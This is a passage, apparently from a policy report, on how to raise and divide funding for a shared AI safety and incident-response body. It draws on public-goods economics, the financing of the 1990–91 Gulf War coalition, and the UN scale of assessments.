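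### Benefits that only contributors receive

Selective incentives, benefits that go only to contributors, can lead small members to pay. A shared safety body can offer public recognition, a say in its technical standards or early warning of new attacks. If the response service sells seats on a technical committee for $2 million each, and a seat is worth $3 million to each of B, C, D and E, all four will buy one.

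But if A cares only about total spending, it will cut its payment from $40 million to $32 million. The seats will then have spread the cost more fairly without enlarging the service. To raise the total, the private benefit must go to the actor deciding whether to add the next dollar. If every dollar A gave also bought it 20 cents' worth of influence, A would keep paying until 40/G fell to 0.80, at a total of $50 million. Whether a safety body should sell influence is a separate question, particularly if it tests the contributor's models.

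Developers' current contributions offer some support for this account. Amazon and Meta pay dues to the Frontier Model Forum, which shares information only among members, but neither is known to have donated to the AI Safety Fund, which pays for research that outsiders can use. However, both joined the Forum after its founders had set up the fund, so they may never have been seriously asked to donate.

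Private benefits also help to explain why the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project each attracted several contributors, when the simple model predicts only one. Four developers that create a fund together all get credit for it, and any one of them would be conspicuous if it stayed out. A philanthropic donor may value giving itself. These explanations don't require donors to have equal stakes, and they don't show that the pool was close to the best total.

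### When the best or the weakest effort decides the result

In the cases so far, the result depends on the sum of all contributions. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared this with two other cases, one where the weakest effort decides the result and one where the best effort does. Blomquist and colleagues apply both to AI safety. Varian pictures the weakest-effort case as a city wall that attackers can climb at its lowest section, and the best-effort case as a set of walls of which only the highest matters.

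The rule changes the prediction even when the stakes stay the same.

| What decides the level of service | What A to E provide separately | What would be best for the five together |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of payments | A pays $40 million | A total of $100 million |
| Best single effort | One actor pays: A $40 million, B $25 million or C $15 million | One project costing $100 million |
| Weakest effort | Everyone pays the same amount, up to $10 million each | Everyone pays $20 million |

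Under the best-effort rule, Varian expects the actor with the highest benefit-cost ratio to pay, as under the sum rule. The running example also has other stable outcomes. Once B has built a $25 million project, A can't add $15 million to it. A would have to spend $40 million on a better project of its own, which would increase A's benefit by only about $19 million. The group could therefore settle for B's project, or even for C's.

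Under the weakest-effort rule, nobody gains by doing more than the least active member. D and E won't go beyond $10 million each, so the others stop there too. All of them could also stop at a lower amount, because each gives only as much as it expects the others to give. A might want to subsidize D and E. At $10 million each, A could spend $3 to fund one more dollar of effort each from itself, D and E, and it would gain $4 if B and C matched the increase. A would have to require D and E to maintain their own payments, since otherwise they would replace their money with A's.

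Experiments support the theoretical ranking. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had participants contribute in sequence under the different rules. As they expected, free-riding was lowest when the smallest contribution decided the outcome and highest when the largest one did. They offered this as one reason people generally free-ride far less than the traditional theory predicts.

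Test methods are mostly best-effort goods. If one team produces a reliable test of whether a model can help someone make a virus more dangerous, five inferior tests of the same ability add little. The danger is that every developer waits for someone else to build the test, or that several pay for overlapping versions. But tests for different risks add up, so the value of a full testing programme depends on the best test for each risk, summed across risks.

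Incident alerts are closer to a sum, because each company sees only part of what attackers and malfunctioning agents are doing. Another company's reports can fill the gaps, as OpenAI and Hugging Face found when they compared their evidence in July. Alerts also depend partly on the best single effort, because one prompt and accurate warning about a software flaw can protect everyone who reads it, and a second report of the same flaw adds much less.

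Containment often depends on the participant that does the least. If ten companies receive a warning and nine repair the flaw, an agent can still use the tenth company's machines to attack the rest. Responders' time, by contrast, can be pooled across contributors. A response service therefore needs a central team funded by everyone's contributions and a minimum level of preparation at every participant. More money for the central team won't help much if one member has nobody who can shut down its servers at night.

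### Rivalry and uncertain stakes

In the model so far, the actors are indifferent to one another's success, but AI developers compete for customers, staff and technical leadership. Suppose A counts every dollar of benefit to its rival B as a 40-cent loss to itself. A's effective stake then falls from 40 to 30, because 40% of B's stake of 25 is subtracted from it. A pays $30 million instead of $40 million, and the other actors still pay nothing, so C, D and E lose protection even though they are not part of the rivalry.

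Rivalry probably affects some kinds of contribution more than others. Membership dues will not slow a frontier developer's research, but lending its best security engineers might, as might giving away computing power when it has too little for its own work. Reporting a weakness in its model could immediately help a competitor. A developer in a close race may therefore give money more readily than staff, computing power or information, even when the shared body needs those more.

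Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the race between AI labs. Each lab divides its computing power between customers, research into more capable models and safety research. The lab that arrives first gains commercially, but all the labs share the risk of a catastrophe. In Gan's example, three competing labs take 18 months to pass through a critical period of development, compared with 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power goes to capability research. If only one lab follows the rule, its rivals slow down only partially.

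Gan chose these numbers to illustrate the model, not as estimates. The model also concerns speed, which is worth far more to a lab than the membership fee of a shared body. But the finding about restraint by one lab gives a fundraiser reason to doubt that one developer's example will bring the others in, especially if contributing would slow them down.

Uncertainty can change who pays as well as how much. If A thinks the response team has only an even chance of being able to help, A's expected stake falls to 20. If B remains confident, it now has the largest stake and would pay $25 million, while A would pay nothing. Evidence that the team works, such as a successful exercise, could therefore raise contributions by making potential contributors more confident.

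Each actor may know its own stake but have to guess the others'. Barbieri and Malueg show that, when contributors have private information, crowding-out can be less than, equal to or greater than one for one. A $30 million grant may therefore displace more or less than $30 million in other contributions. An actor that expects to pay according to its stake also has an incentive to understate it.

A developer may have too small a stake even when it estimates the danger accurately. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, observe that a company can lose no more than it can pay, and so may give too little weight to the largest catastrophes. Much of the harm would also fall on people who are not its customers. If A to E are all companies, their stakes may leave out most of the public's interest in the service. In that case, $100 million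 would be the best total for the companies but too little for everyone else.

### Five factors for cooperation

Askell and her colleagues, all three then at OpenAI, examined when competing companies would develop AI responsibly if each expected to gain by cutting corners. They identified five factors that make cooperation more likely. Each company is more willing to cooperate when it:

- trusts the others to cooperate (high trust);
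- expects a large gain if everyone cooperates (shared upside);
- would lose little if it cooperated and the others didn't (low exposure);
- would gain little by exploiting the others' cooperation (low advantage);
- expects a large loss if nobody cooperates (shared downside).

The factors come from comparing a company's expected value if it cooperates with its expected value if it holds back, given the chance it assigns that the other company will cooperate. The same comparison works for payments to a shared body. Suppose A already pays $40 million, and A and B are each considering an extra $10 million. The table shows A's net gain in millions of dollars.

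| | B adds $10 million | B adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A adds $10 million | 6.2 | −1.1 |
| A adds nothing | 8.9 | 0 |

Both actors would benefit if both paid, though B would gain only about $0.1 million. But A is better off not paying, by $1.1 million if B doesn't pay either and by $2.7 million if B does. A therefore has no reason to contribute, even if it completely trusts B to pay. For A to contribute, something has to change the payoffs, such as a private benefit for contributors or an agreement that makes one payment depend on the other.

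Trust that others will pay can even reduce contributions. Suppose that anyone who adds $10 million also receives early warnings worth $2 million. A now gains $0.9 million by paying if B does not, but loses $0.7 million by paying if B does. It will pay only if it thinks B's chance of paying is below about 57%. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in their notes, where they exclude situations in which each party prefers to do the opposite of the other. Funding a central team can easily create such a situation, because one party's dollar makes the next dollar less valuable. When the weakest effort decides the result, by contrast, a party has more reason to contribute if it is confident that others will do their part.

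The other factors help explain which contributions developers find easiest. Exposure is low for dues, since a company that pays while its rival doesn't loses only a little money. It is much higher for information about an unrepaired flaw, though the Frontier Model Forum's limits on how members may use shared information reduce it. Askell and colleagues argue that the advantage from holding back is greatest between close competitors, because a small gain in speed may then decide who leads.

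Liability and regulation also make neglect less profitable and increase everyone's losses if nobody acts. A developer facing a lawsuit over an escaped agent may see a response service as a way to limit damages, but the same lawsuit may make it afraid to report what happened. A fundraiser therefore has to apply the factors separately to money, staff and incident reports.

Askell and colleagues deliberately keep their analysis simple. They treat cooperation as a choice between two actions, although companies can contribute to different degrees, and they assume that each side correctly understands what the other has done. This assumption often fails for responsible development, because outsiders can't easily see how carefully a developer works. A shared body could make it hold for financial contributions by publishing each payment.

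They also analyse companies mainly as profit-seekers to consider a bad case. They do not think this describes real companies well, and warn that treating companies this way may encourage them to behave accordingly. Employees and executives can care about preventing harm to strangers. Such concern would raise contributions above the model's prediction, though it is harder for a fundraiser to measure in advance than a company's exposure to incidents.

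Repeated dealings make cooperation easier, because a company that holds back this year may lose its partners' help next year. Askell and colleagues add that very rapid progress could weaken this incentive. A developer that expects to be far ahead of its rivals within a year has little reason to care whether they will cooperate with it afterwards.

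## Choosing whom to ask and in what order

Those with the most to gain from a shared service may not agree to pay for it. Past requests to coalitions offer some evidence of who will. The best documented is the United States' request for help with the cost of the Gulf War of 1990–91, which raised almost $54 billion, nearly all of it from six governments.

### How the United States asked

Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990. The United States sent forces to Saudi Arabia that month, and in early September two delegations set out to raise money. Treasury Secretary Nicholas Brady went to France, Britain, South Korea and Japan, while Secretary of State James Baker visited the oil-rich Gulf states. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gulf Watch*, they wanted at least $25 billion, partly for American military costs and partly for poor countries hurt by the trade embargo against Iraq. Brady said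 the administration had a specific target for each nation.

The Gulf states agreed quickly. An Air Force chronology on the Defense Department website GulfLINK (1996) records that on September 6 Saudi Arabia promised $500 million a month for the military effort and $4 billion a year for the damaged economies. The next day, Kuwait's exiled emir offered $5 billion, split about evenly between the two purposes. The Los Angeles Times' *Kuwait Offers $5 Billion for Drive Against Iraq* (1990) called this the first definite sum Baker had obtained and reported that the Saudi details were unsettled, so the Saudi promise was probably less firm than the chronology suggests.

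Elsewhere, governments mostly refused at first. West Germany decided not to fund the force but offered planes and ships to carry troops, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies' *Wednesday, September 5, 1990*. On September 7, the foreign ministers of the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, offered aid to Jordan, Turkey and Egypt but nothing for the American buildup. Italy's foreign minister cited the principle of "no taxation without representation", the Los Angeles Times reported. President Bush had decided alone to send troops, and the Europeans wanted to contribute directly rather than through Washington.

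Japan's prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu, also turned Brady down. Japan had already promised $1 billion for the multinational force. Members of Congress thought that was far too little for a rich country that depended on Middle Eastern oil.

Japan and West Germany gave way within about ten days. Japan added $3 billion to its offer on September 14, and West Germany pledged $2 billion on September 15, though part of each sum went to other countries.

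By the end of this first round, the three Gulf states, Japan, Germany and South Korea had pledged $9.7 billion to the United States. That was 88% of what it spent on the buildup in 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies Pledge 88% of U.S. Gulf Costs for 1990*. Bush doubled the force in November, and in January 1991 the administration asked for more money to cover January to March. The same six governments pledged another $44.8 billion. The White House warned them it would expect more if the war lasted beyond March, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported, but the fighting ended before then.

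### What the allies paid

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, tracked the money. Its *Operations Desert Shield/Storm* (1992) reports where the pledges stood in the spring of 1992, after some revisions.

| Contributor | Pledged for 1990 ($ million) | Pledged for 1991 ($ million) | Paid in cash ($ million) | Paid in goods and services ($ million) | Total paid ($ million) |
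|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 3,339 | 13,500 | 12,809 | 4,030 | 16,839 |
| Kuwait | 2,506 | 13,500 | 16,015 | 43 | 16,058 |
| Japan | 1,680 | 8,332 | 9,441 | 571 | 10,012 |
| Germany | 1,072 | 5,500 | 5,772 | 683 | 6,455 |
| United Arab Emirates | 1,000 | 3,088 | 3,870 | 218 | 4,088 |
| South Korea | 80 | 275 | 150 | 101 | 251 |
| Others | 3 | 23 | 7 | 22 | 29 |
| All | 9,680 | 44,218 | 48,064 | 5,668 | 53,732 |

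The three Gulf states paid 69% of the total. Germany and South Korea fell short partly because the war ended before the United States needed everything they offered. Germany had made available more than $200 million of ammunition that the Defense Department no longer wanted.

The share of the war's cost that the allies paid depends on which costs are counted. In GAO's testimony to Congress, *Allied Contributions in Support of Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, Conahan (1991) put the Defense Department's added costs from the crisis at about $61 billion. The allies eventually paid about 88% of that. But the United States also spent about $50 billion on paying, equipping and maintaining its force of 540,000 people, and up to $10 billion on related costs. The allies paid about half of the combined total, which was more than $100 billion.

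Even the American share of the additional cost varies between accounts. MEES's *Allied Contributions to the US War Effort Total $53.7bn* (1992) reports the Defense Department's May 1992 figure of $7.3 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Costs of Major U.S. Wars and Recent U.S. Overseas Military Operations* gives $4.7 billion, based on the department's figures from January 1993. The House Budget Committee Democratic staff's *Cost of the 1991 Gulf War* (2006) gives $2.1 billion, partly because it leaves out equipment that the United States lost and did not replace. By all three figures, other governments paid most of the additional cost.

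The allies paid well after they made their pledges. The Los Angeles Times' *Paying the Costs*, an undated early tally, shows about $15 billion received and nearly $39 billion still owed. Congress then barred arms sales to countries that had not paid in full, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gulf War Bills Top $32 Billion in the Latest U.S. Accounting*. GAO's *Persian Gulf* (1991) reports that the allies had paid 94% of their pledges to the United States by mid-November 1991. A separate group of 24 nations and the European Commission had pledged $16.2 billion in economic aid to countries hurt by the crisis, but had paid only about 65% of it by October. Much of that aid was loans and grants for particular projects, which take longer to pay out, so the gap does not prove that these donors were less willing to pay.

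Japan's pledge of $9 billion in January 1991 caused a dispute over who would receive the money. American officials believed all of it was for the United States, but Japan said it was for the whole multinational force. Conahan knew of no signed agreement. The yen also fell before Japan's parliament approved the money, so the pledge was worth less in dollars. In July, Bush accepted the Japanese position, and the United States ended up with $668 million less than expected. A written pledge that named the recipient and the currency would have prevented most of this confusion.

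### Why they gave, and why some gave cash and others troops

*Burden-sharing in the Persian Gulf War* (Bennett, Lepgold and Unger, 1994) compares several explanations for how much states contribute to a coalition. One is that states free-ride on the largest member, as in Olson and Zeckhauser's theory of alliances. The others are the threat a state faces, its dependence on the coalition's leader and its domestic politics.

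Free-riding helps explain why the United States did so much of the fighting and why most countries sent it no money. It also fits West Germany's first answer, which was that the deployment was mainly American and so "should be paid for by one nation". That is how a German official put it, according to *Our Ounce of Prevention Saves the Allies Billions*, a Los Angeles Times opinion article that accused Germany and Japan of shirking. But free-riding does not explain why Germany and Japan later paid billions of dollars for an operation that had already begun.

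The Gulf states' payments are easier to explain by the threat from Iraq. Kuwait had lost its territory, and Iraqi troops near the Saudi border could have reached Saudi Arabia's main oil fields. The United Arab Emirates was close enough to fear being next. These governments also had oil wealth, so they could pay for protection that their own armies could not provide.

Japan was far from Iraq and could have let others pay, so both the free-riding and threat explanations predict a small contribution. Bennett, Lepgold and Unger conclude that Japan's large payment fits its dependence on the United States instead. They are cautious about this evidence, because Japan depended so heavily on its ally that the theory predicted a large payment. A refusal would have been strong evidence against the theory, but the payment is weaker evidence for it. Germany and South Korea also relied on American troops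 for their defence, and dependence probably mattered there too.

Domestic politics explains why these contributions took the form of money better than it explains their size. Most interpreters of Japan's constitution thought it prohibited sending forces abroad, and most Japanese people supported that limit. West Germany faced similar legal and political objections to sending troops to the Gulf. Paying let both governments satisfy an ally without asking voters to accept a combat role. Both countries later relaxed these limits. Japan's parliament allowed limited participation in UN peacekeeping in June 1992, and Germany later sent troops to a UN operation in Somalia without amending its constitution.

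Egypt was in the opposite position, with a large army but little money. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that Egypt offered a substantial number of troops but could not transport them, so several NATO members individually agreed to provide aircraft and ships. Britain and France also sent forces. Conahan counted 49 countries that gave some support and 36 that sent military forces or support units, far more than the six that provided the money.

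Some contributors also received something in return. On the day the fundraising delegations began their visits, the White House said it would ask Congress to forgive Egypt's $7 billion military debt. Syria, which sent troops, was to get about $1 billion in Saudi aid for opposing Iraq, according to Rubin's *The Allies and the Baker Trip* (1990). The Institute for Palestine Studies' *Friday, September 14, 1990* records that American officials were planning to sell Saudi Arabia about $20 billion of weapons. These benefits don't prove that any contributor would have refused without them. Egypt, for example, had its own reasons to oppose Iraq, including the chance to regain influence among Arab states.

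A fundraiser should find out what each party can give before deciding what to ask for. A company that refuses to lend engineers may still pay dues, and a university with no money to spare may lend two good investigators if someone else covers their travel.

### The wider appeal for Korea

The United Nations asked more widely in 1950, after North Korea invaded South Korea. In July, Secretary-General Trygve Lie requested help, particularly ground troops, from more than fifty member governments. Fifteen countries besides the United States eventually sent combat forces, and a few others sent medical units. The United States still provided about half of the ground forces and most of the air and naval forces. South Korea supplied most of the remaining soldiers.

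Fewer than a third of the governments Lie approached sent what he most wanted. Many had small armies or were still recovering from the Second World War, and they may have refused a more personal request too. The appeal gave the operation international support that the United States could not have supplied alone, but did little to reduce the American military burden.

The Gulf request also divided the fighting unevenly. Its advantage was that it matched a capable provider with governments that could pay, and specified the sums requested from them. A shared incident-response team could work the same way, with a few experienced organisations supplying most of the responders and others covering the cost.

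### A few large givers or many small ones

The Gulf record supports seeking money from a few large givers. Contributors outside the main six together paid only $29 million, less than 0.1% of the total. A small body that spent months negotiating with dozens of such donors could easily use up much of what they gave.

But relying on a few donors is risky. If Saudi Arabia or Kuwait had withdrawn, the United States would have lost nearly a third of the money. A large donor can also demand more influence, which is a particular problem for a body that tests the donor's products. Two or three main contributors with similar shares would be safer than one, even if the largest contributor could pay for everything.

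Other contributions, such as incident reports and quick repairs, need many participants. For these, a fundraiser can appeal broadly, ideally asking little of each participant. A small company could pay nothing into the central fund but name someone to answer alerts at night.

### Private soundings and public pressure

Baker and Brady asked in private meetings, but newspapers soon reported the answers. Public criticism seems to have influenced Japan. The opinion article on burden-sharing says that Japan doubled an early pledge in response to it, and complaints in Congress came shortly before the larger offer of September 14. West Germany made its pledge the next day. Such criticism was unusually effective because both countries depended on the United States for their defence, and an angry Congress could have reconsidered that commitment.

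A new safety body has no comparable leverage over a large developer. Publicly criticizing a company that has declined to pay could make its executives defend the refusal, and could damage a relationship the body needs for access to models. Such criticism also leaves the fundraiser with little to offer in the next conversation.

Private talks let a potential contributor discuss what it could offer without committing itself. In November 1990, Saudi Arabia and Egypt privately assured Baker that their forces would fight beside the Americans, but were reluctant to say so publicly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies Quietly Assure Baker They'll Fight* (1990). But the giver of a private promise can later deny it or explain it differently, as happened with Japan's $9 billion. A fundraiser should therefore hold the first conversations in private, then write down the amount and terms and publish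 the contributor's name once it has agreed. A public list of contributors puts some pressure on the others without accusing them of anything.

Separate conversations also have a legal advantage for AI developers, whose joint meetings have already raised antitrust concerns. A neutral body can ask each company what it would give without the companies discussing money with one another. It still needs legal advice, especially if it plans to tell one competitor what another has offered.

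### Whether the leader should pay first

The United States committed itself before it asked anyone else for money. The Department of Defense's *Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* (1992) argues that this gave the other coalition members confidence, and that the commitment was credible because the United States was willing and able to do much of the job alone. It adds that allies were reluctant only when they doubted America's commitment. The department was describing its own success, so it had a reason to emphasize American leadership. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait pledged quickly, which is consistent with the department's account, but the threat from Iraq could explain their speed equally well.

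Paying first can reduce others' incentive to contribute. Once American troops were in Saudi Arabia, other countries would benefit from their presence whether or not they paid, and the German official's remark shows that at least one government noticed this. In the example of A to E, A's payment of $40 million left the others no reason to add anything.

A leader can limit the problem by paying for a specific part of the service and leaving the rest unfunded. A large developer might pay for an incident-response team's director, secure communications and four responders for two years. Others could then see that the team exists and judge its work, but they would know that it can't provide round-the-clock cover without their contributions. The leader has to be willing to leave that gap open, because if everyone expects it to pay in the end, a partial offer gives them no more reason to contribute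 than a full one.

The US experience also suggests asking the most exposed parties early. Within two days Baker had a promise from Saudi Arabia and a specific sum from Kuwait, and American officials were then more disappointed with Japan because others had already agreed. But Brady was in Tokyo while Baker was in the Gulf, so the United States did not compare one order of asking with another. We cannot tell how much of Japan's later increase was due to the Gulf pledges and how much to Congress.

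### Linking the request to other interests

Offering a contributor something it wants can make agreement easier, but it can be expensive. The United States forgave $7 billion of Egypt's debt, which was more than the United Arab Emirates' whole payment, although Egypt might never have repaid all of that debt. A fundraiser that grants one contributor a special benefit should expect others to ask for the same.

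Governments can offer AI companies useful benefits at little expense. They can settle the legal doubts about information sharing and give companies that join a response service a single contact instead of several agencies. Large customers could ask their suppliers to participate when negotiating contracts. Both governments and large customers control something the companies need, which a new safety body usually does not, so it may be worth persuading one of them to make the first approach.

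The body should not offer contributors easier tests, advance control over a critical report, or protection from liability for incidents they cause, because tying these benefits to contributions would damage it. Whether members should get priority during an emergency is less clear. They reasonably expect help, but a serious incident at a non-member may threaten more people. The body should settle this before it sells memberships.

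### Whom an AI safety body should approach

The candidates have different reasons to contribute and different things to give.

| Potential contributor | Most useful contribution | Main reason to agree | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Money, model access and incident reports | Their models may cause or suffer an incident | Rivalry, secrecy and fear of lawsuits |
| Cloud and chip companies | Computing power, money and technical staff | Incidents affect their customers and machines | They also sell to, or compete with, developers |
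| Large users, such as banks and hospital groups | Dues and prompt repair of their own systems | They could suffer the harm directly | Each may expect developers to pay |
| Governments with frontier developers | Start-up money, legal guidance and official contacts | They are responsible for security and for local companies | Other governments may distrust their control |
| Governments without frontier developers | Local reporting, investigators and international support | Foreign models can harm their citizens | Limited money and little say over the models |

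Frontier developers are the natural place to start because only they can supply access to their models. A fundraiser should speak first to the two or three whose customers and legal exposure give them the largest stakes, and to the government that would host the team. If they all refuse, approaching smaller donors is unlikely to help, because smaller donors will ask why the companies that build the models aren't paying. An early refusal may also mean that the plan is too expensive or that companies don't trust the proposed host.

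Cloud and chip companies can come next. Like the Saudi government, which provided fuel, water and transport, they can provide supplies that a response team would otherwise have to buy. They can also see some incidents that a developer cannot, because the affected machines are in their data centres. Their support would make the service less dependent on the developers it may have to investigate.

Large users resemble Japan more than Saudi Arabia. They benefit from the protection and can pay, but few have specialists who could investigate an advanced model. The fundraiser can ask their industry associations for a collective payment instead of negotiating with hundreds of hospitals or banks. It should also ask each user to keep its own emergency contacts and handle its own repairs.

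Governments without frontier developers are likely to repeat the European objection of 1990. If an American body makes all the decisions and sends them a bill, they may prefer to pay for their own institutes. Offering them seats on the body's council, or letting them contribute investigators whom they continue to employ, would partly address this concern. The poorest governments, which are least able to monitor AI systems, should probably receive money for training instead of paying a small fee.

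### The UK's G20 plan and the Dumfries House Principles

The UK is trying to assemble such a group of governments. In December 2026, The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported that the UK wants to use its G20 presidency to create a regulatory "coalition of the willing" on AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham planned to describe his ideas at the G20 meeting in Florida later that month. The newspaper did not mention a shared fund.

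The G20 includes governments with and without frontier developers, so it would be a useful place to ask for reporting contacts and legal cooperation. It is less suited to a first request for money, because a public appeal to the whole group could produce polite support but few payments, as the Korean appeal did. The UK could speak privately to a few willing governments beforehand and announce their contributions at the meeting. The UK cannot do most of the work alone, as the United States could in the Gulf, but its AI Security Institute already has staff and runs a pooled research fund. Offering some of those staff would give other governments something definite to join.

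In a separate British initiative, King Charles III hosted AI executives at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and on December 4 they gathered again at Buckingham Palace to launch the Dumfries House Principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that organizes international discussions, published the text that day, according to the Associated Press' *King Charles III and Tech Leaders Unveil Principles* (2026). The ten principles include commitments to honesty, transparency and human control of AI. Under one, developers and deployers should share responsibility proportionately for foreseeable harms.

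Accounts differ on how firmly the companies committed. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites a BBC report that Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were among the signatories. The National says the industry backs the principles and names executives from the same companies and Amazon as guests at the launch, but does not report that anyone signed. This leaves it unclear whether Amazon signed. LaCasse adds that it is uncertain whether the principles bind the companies.

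Neither account reports a promise of money, staff or computing power for a shared body. A fundraiser can still cite the principle of proportionate responsibility to each company that endorsed it, and ask what the company would pay towards a response service and when.

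## Setting each contributor's share

Once a company or government agrees in principle to help pay for a response service, it will ask how much it owes and why. Its share should follow from a rule that the other contributors find reasonable. The rule also has to leave each contributor better off than it would be if the request failed (its fall-back). A rule that looks fair can still set a contributor's share higher than the service is worth to it.

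### Four rules for dividing a cost

A fundraiser can divide a budget equally, or according to what contributors can afford, how much they benefit, or how much risk they create.

| Rule | One contributor's payment | Data needed | How a contributor could lower its payment | Who would object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Budget ÷ number of contributors | A list of contributors | Join through an association, so that several companies count as one | Small companies and poor countries |
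| Ability to pay | Budget × its income ÷ everyone's income | Company accounts or national income | Book income in an affiliate that hasn't joined | Rich contributors with little use for the service |
| Benefit received | Budget × its stake ÷ everyone's stakes | Estimates of what each would lose without the service | Claim that it hardly needs the service | Likely victims of incidents |
| Risk created | Budget × expected harm from its systems ÷ expected harm from everyone's | The likelihood and cost of the incidents each could cause | Report fewer incidents or exaggerate its safeguards | Developers of the most capable models |

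Equal shares require no confidential information, which makes them attractive when the fee is small and the companies are similar. They work badly when contributors differ greatly in size.

Setting shares by ability to pay helps poorer contributors, but the richest contributor may not have the largest stake. Suppose D is a chip company that earns half the five actors' combined revenue. It would owe $50 million of a $100 million budget, five times its stake, and would refuse to pay.

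Charging contributors according to how much they benefit comes closer to what they would accept, but it gives each one a reason to understate its stake. If D convinced everyone that its stake was 5 instead of 10, its bill would fall from $10 million to about $5.3 million. The fundraiser can check such claims against figures that D already records for other reasons, such as its number of customers or the amount of insurance it buys.

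The rule can also set a larger share for victims than for those who cause the harm. Before the July 2026 attack, it might have set a larger share for Hugging Face than for OpenAI.

Charging developers according to their risk would avoid that result and give them a reason to make their systems safer. But nobody can yet measure the risk well enough to set the charges. Serious incidents are too rare to give a reliable rate for each company. Basing charges on reported incidents would be worse, because a developer that reported honestly would pay more than one that kept quiet, and the response service depends on those reports. A company's lawyers may also worry that a payment labelled a risk charge would look like an admission of fault.

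### Shares that A to E would accept

For A to E, the best total is $100 million, and the fall-back is the $40 million service that A pays for alone. An increase from 40 to 100 multiplies spending by 2.5, so its value to each actor is

stake × ln(2.5), or about 0.916 × stake.

For B, this comes to $22.9 million, the most B will pay. A can pay up to $76.7 million, because it also saves the $40 million it would otherwise spend. These limits assume that any one actor's refusal ends the request, a condition the fundraiser would have to write into the offer.

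| Actor | Most it will pay | Equal shares | Shares equal to stakes | A's 40, with the other 60 split by stake | Workable offer | Net gain from the workable offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76.7 | 20 | 40 | 64 | 46 | 30.7 |
| B | 22.9 | 20 | 25 | 15 | 22.5 | 0.4 |
| C | 13.7 | 20 | 15 | 9 | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| D | 9.2 | 20 | 10 | 6 | 9 | 0.2 |
| E | 9.2 | 20 | 10 | 6 | 9 | 0.2 |

All figures are in millions of dollars a year.

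Equal shares of $20 million would suit A and B, but the other three would refuse to pay. C would be $6.3 million worse off than if the request failed, and D and E would each be $10.8 million worse off.

Shares equal to stakes come much closer, but B, C, D and E would still refuse. B would lose about $2.1 million, C $1.3 million, and D and E $0.8 million each, because the rule shifts to them part of the first $40 million, which A would pay anyway.

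One fix is for A to keep paying its $40 million and to split only the additional $60 million according to stake. A then pays $64 million, B $15 million, C $9 million, and D and E $6 million each. Every contributor gains in proportion to its stake, but A may well object to paying 64% of the cost when it has 40% of the stakes.

A must pay at least $45.0 million, because the other four will pay at most $55.0 million between them. An offer of $46 million for A and $22.5, $13.5, $9 and $9 million for the others is just within everyone's limit. A would pay only $6 million more than it would spend alone, so this is the easier offer to present to A, the one actor the service can't do without.

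Both sides could call this offer unfair. A pays 46% of the budget, more than its 40% of the stakes. Together, B to E pay $54 million and gain less than $1 million, while A gets about 97% of the total gain. In laboratory bargaining games, people often refuse a very small share of a gain even though refusing leaves them with nothing, and a finance director might do the same.

The offer is also fragile, because D would refuse it if its true stake were 9.8 instead of 10, and no fundraiser can estimate a stake that precisely. If A will pay a few million more, the money is best spent on lowering the other four payments.

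### The UN scale of assessments

Governments have used an ability-to-pay formula at the United Nations for decades. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) fixes each member's percentage of the regular budget for 2025 to 2027. The calculation works roughly as follows:

1. It starts with each country's gross national income, the total income of its residents and businesses. It averages results from three-year and six-year periods, so that one unusual year doesn't change a country's share too much.
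2. It reduces the income counted for some countries with heavy foreign debts.
3. It gives relief to countries whose income per person is below the average for all members. The reduction is 80% of the gap. If a country's income per person is half the average, the gap is 50% and the formula counts 40% less of its income. Richer members make up the difference.
4. It applies limits. Every member owes at least 0.001% of the budget, none of the least developed countries owes more than 0.01%, and nobody owes more than 22%.

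The resulting shares are very uneven. The United States owes 22% of the budget, China 20%, Japan 6.9%, Germany 5.7%, the United Kingdom 4.0% and France 3.9%. Together these six owe more than 62%, while more than 20 members owe the minimum. The United States is at the ceiling, so other members cover what it would otherwise owe above 22%. The ceiling benefits the richest member, but it also limits how much the organisation depends on one government.

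The UN General Assembly requires its technical committee to use "reliable, verifiable and comparable data". National income statistics mostly meet that standard, because governments also compile them for lenders, investors and their own budget planners. A government that understated its income to lower its UN dues would have to mislead all of them as well.

Converting incomes into dollars still takes some judgement. For this scale, the United Nations used market exchange rates for most countries but price-adjusted rates for Iran, Lebanon and Venezuela, because market rates there would have distorted the comparison.

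The UN General Assembly adopted the scale by 157 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions. The members that voted against it still owe their shares, though some members pay late. No such vote obliges anyone to make a voluntary contribution.

Other bodies can use the UN's percentages without repeating the negotiation. The secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity does this. The United States has not joined the treaty, so the remaining members have to cover the whole budget, and Bolivia's UN share of 0.018% becomes 0.023% (CBD, 2025). That comes to $6,824 for 2025 and 2026 together.

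Suppose Japan, the United Kingdom, France and Canada agree to raise $10 million a year for a response service. Their UN shares total about 17.3%. Japan's share is 6.93%, two-fifths of that total, so it would pay $4.0 million. By the same calculation, the United Kingdom would pay $2.3 million, France $2.2 million and Canada $1.5 million.

The limits would need to change for such a small group, because four members that each pay at most 22% can raise only 88% of a budget. The floor is also of little use, since 0.001% of $10 million is $100, which is less than it would cost to process an invoice.

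Companies can't use the scale, and its long averaging periods would suit them poorly. An AI developer founded two years ago would have almost no income over a six-year period, even if it now had some of the most capable models in the world. A formula for developers should use income from the latest year, or perhaps the latest two.

### NATO's spending targets

NATO's best-known spending target concerns a different kind of burden-sharing. Each member promises to spend a certain percentage of its gross domestic product (GDP) on defence, but hardly any of that money goes to NATO. A government's spending on its own armed forces, including the tanks it buys for its army, counts towards the target, as does its spending on other allies' forces and on the needs of the alliance as a whole (NATO, 2026).

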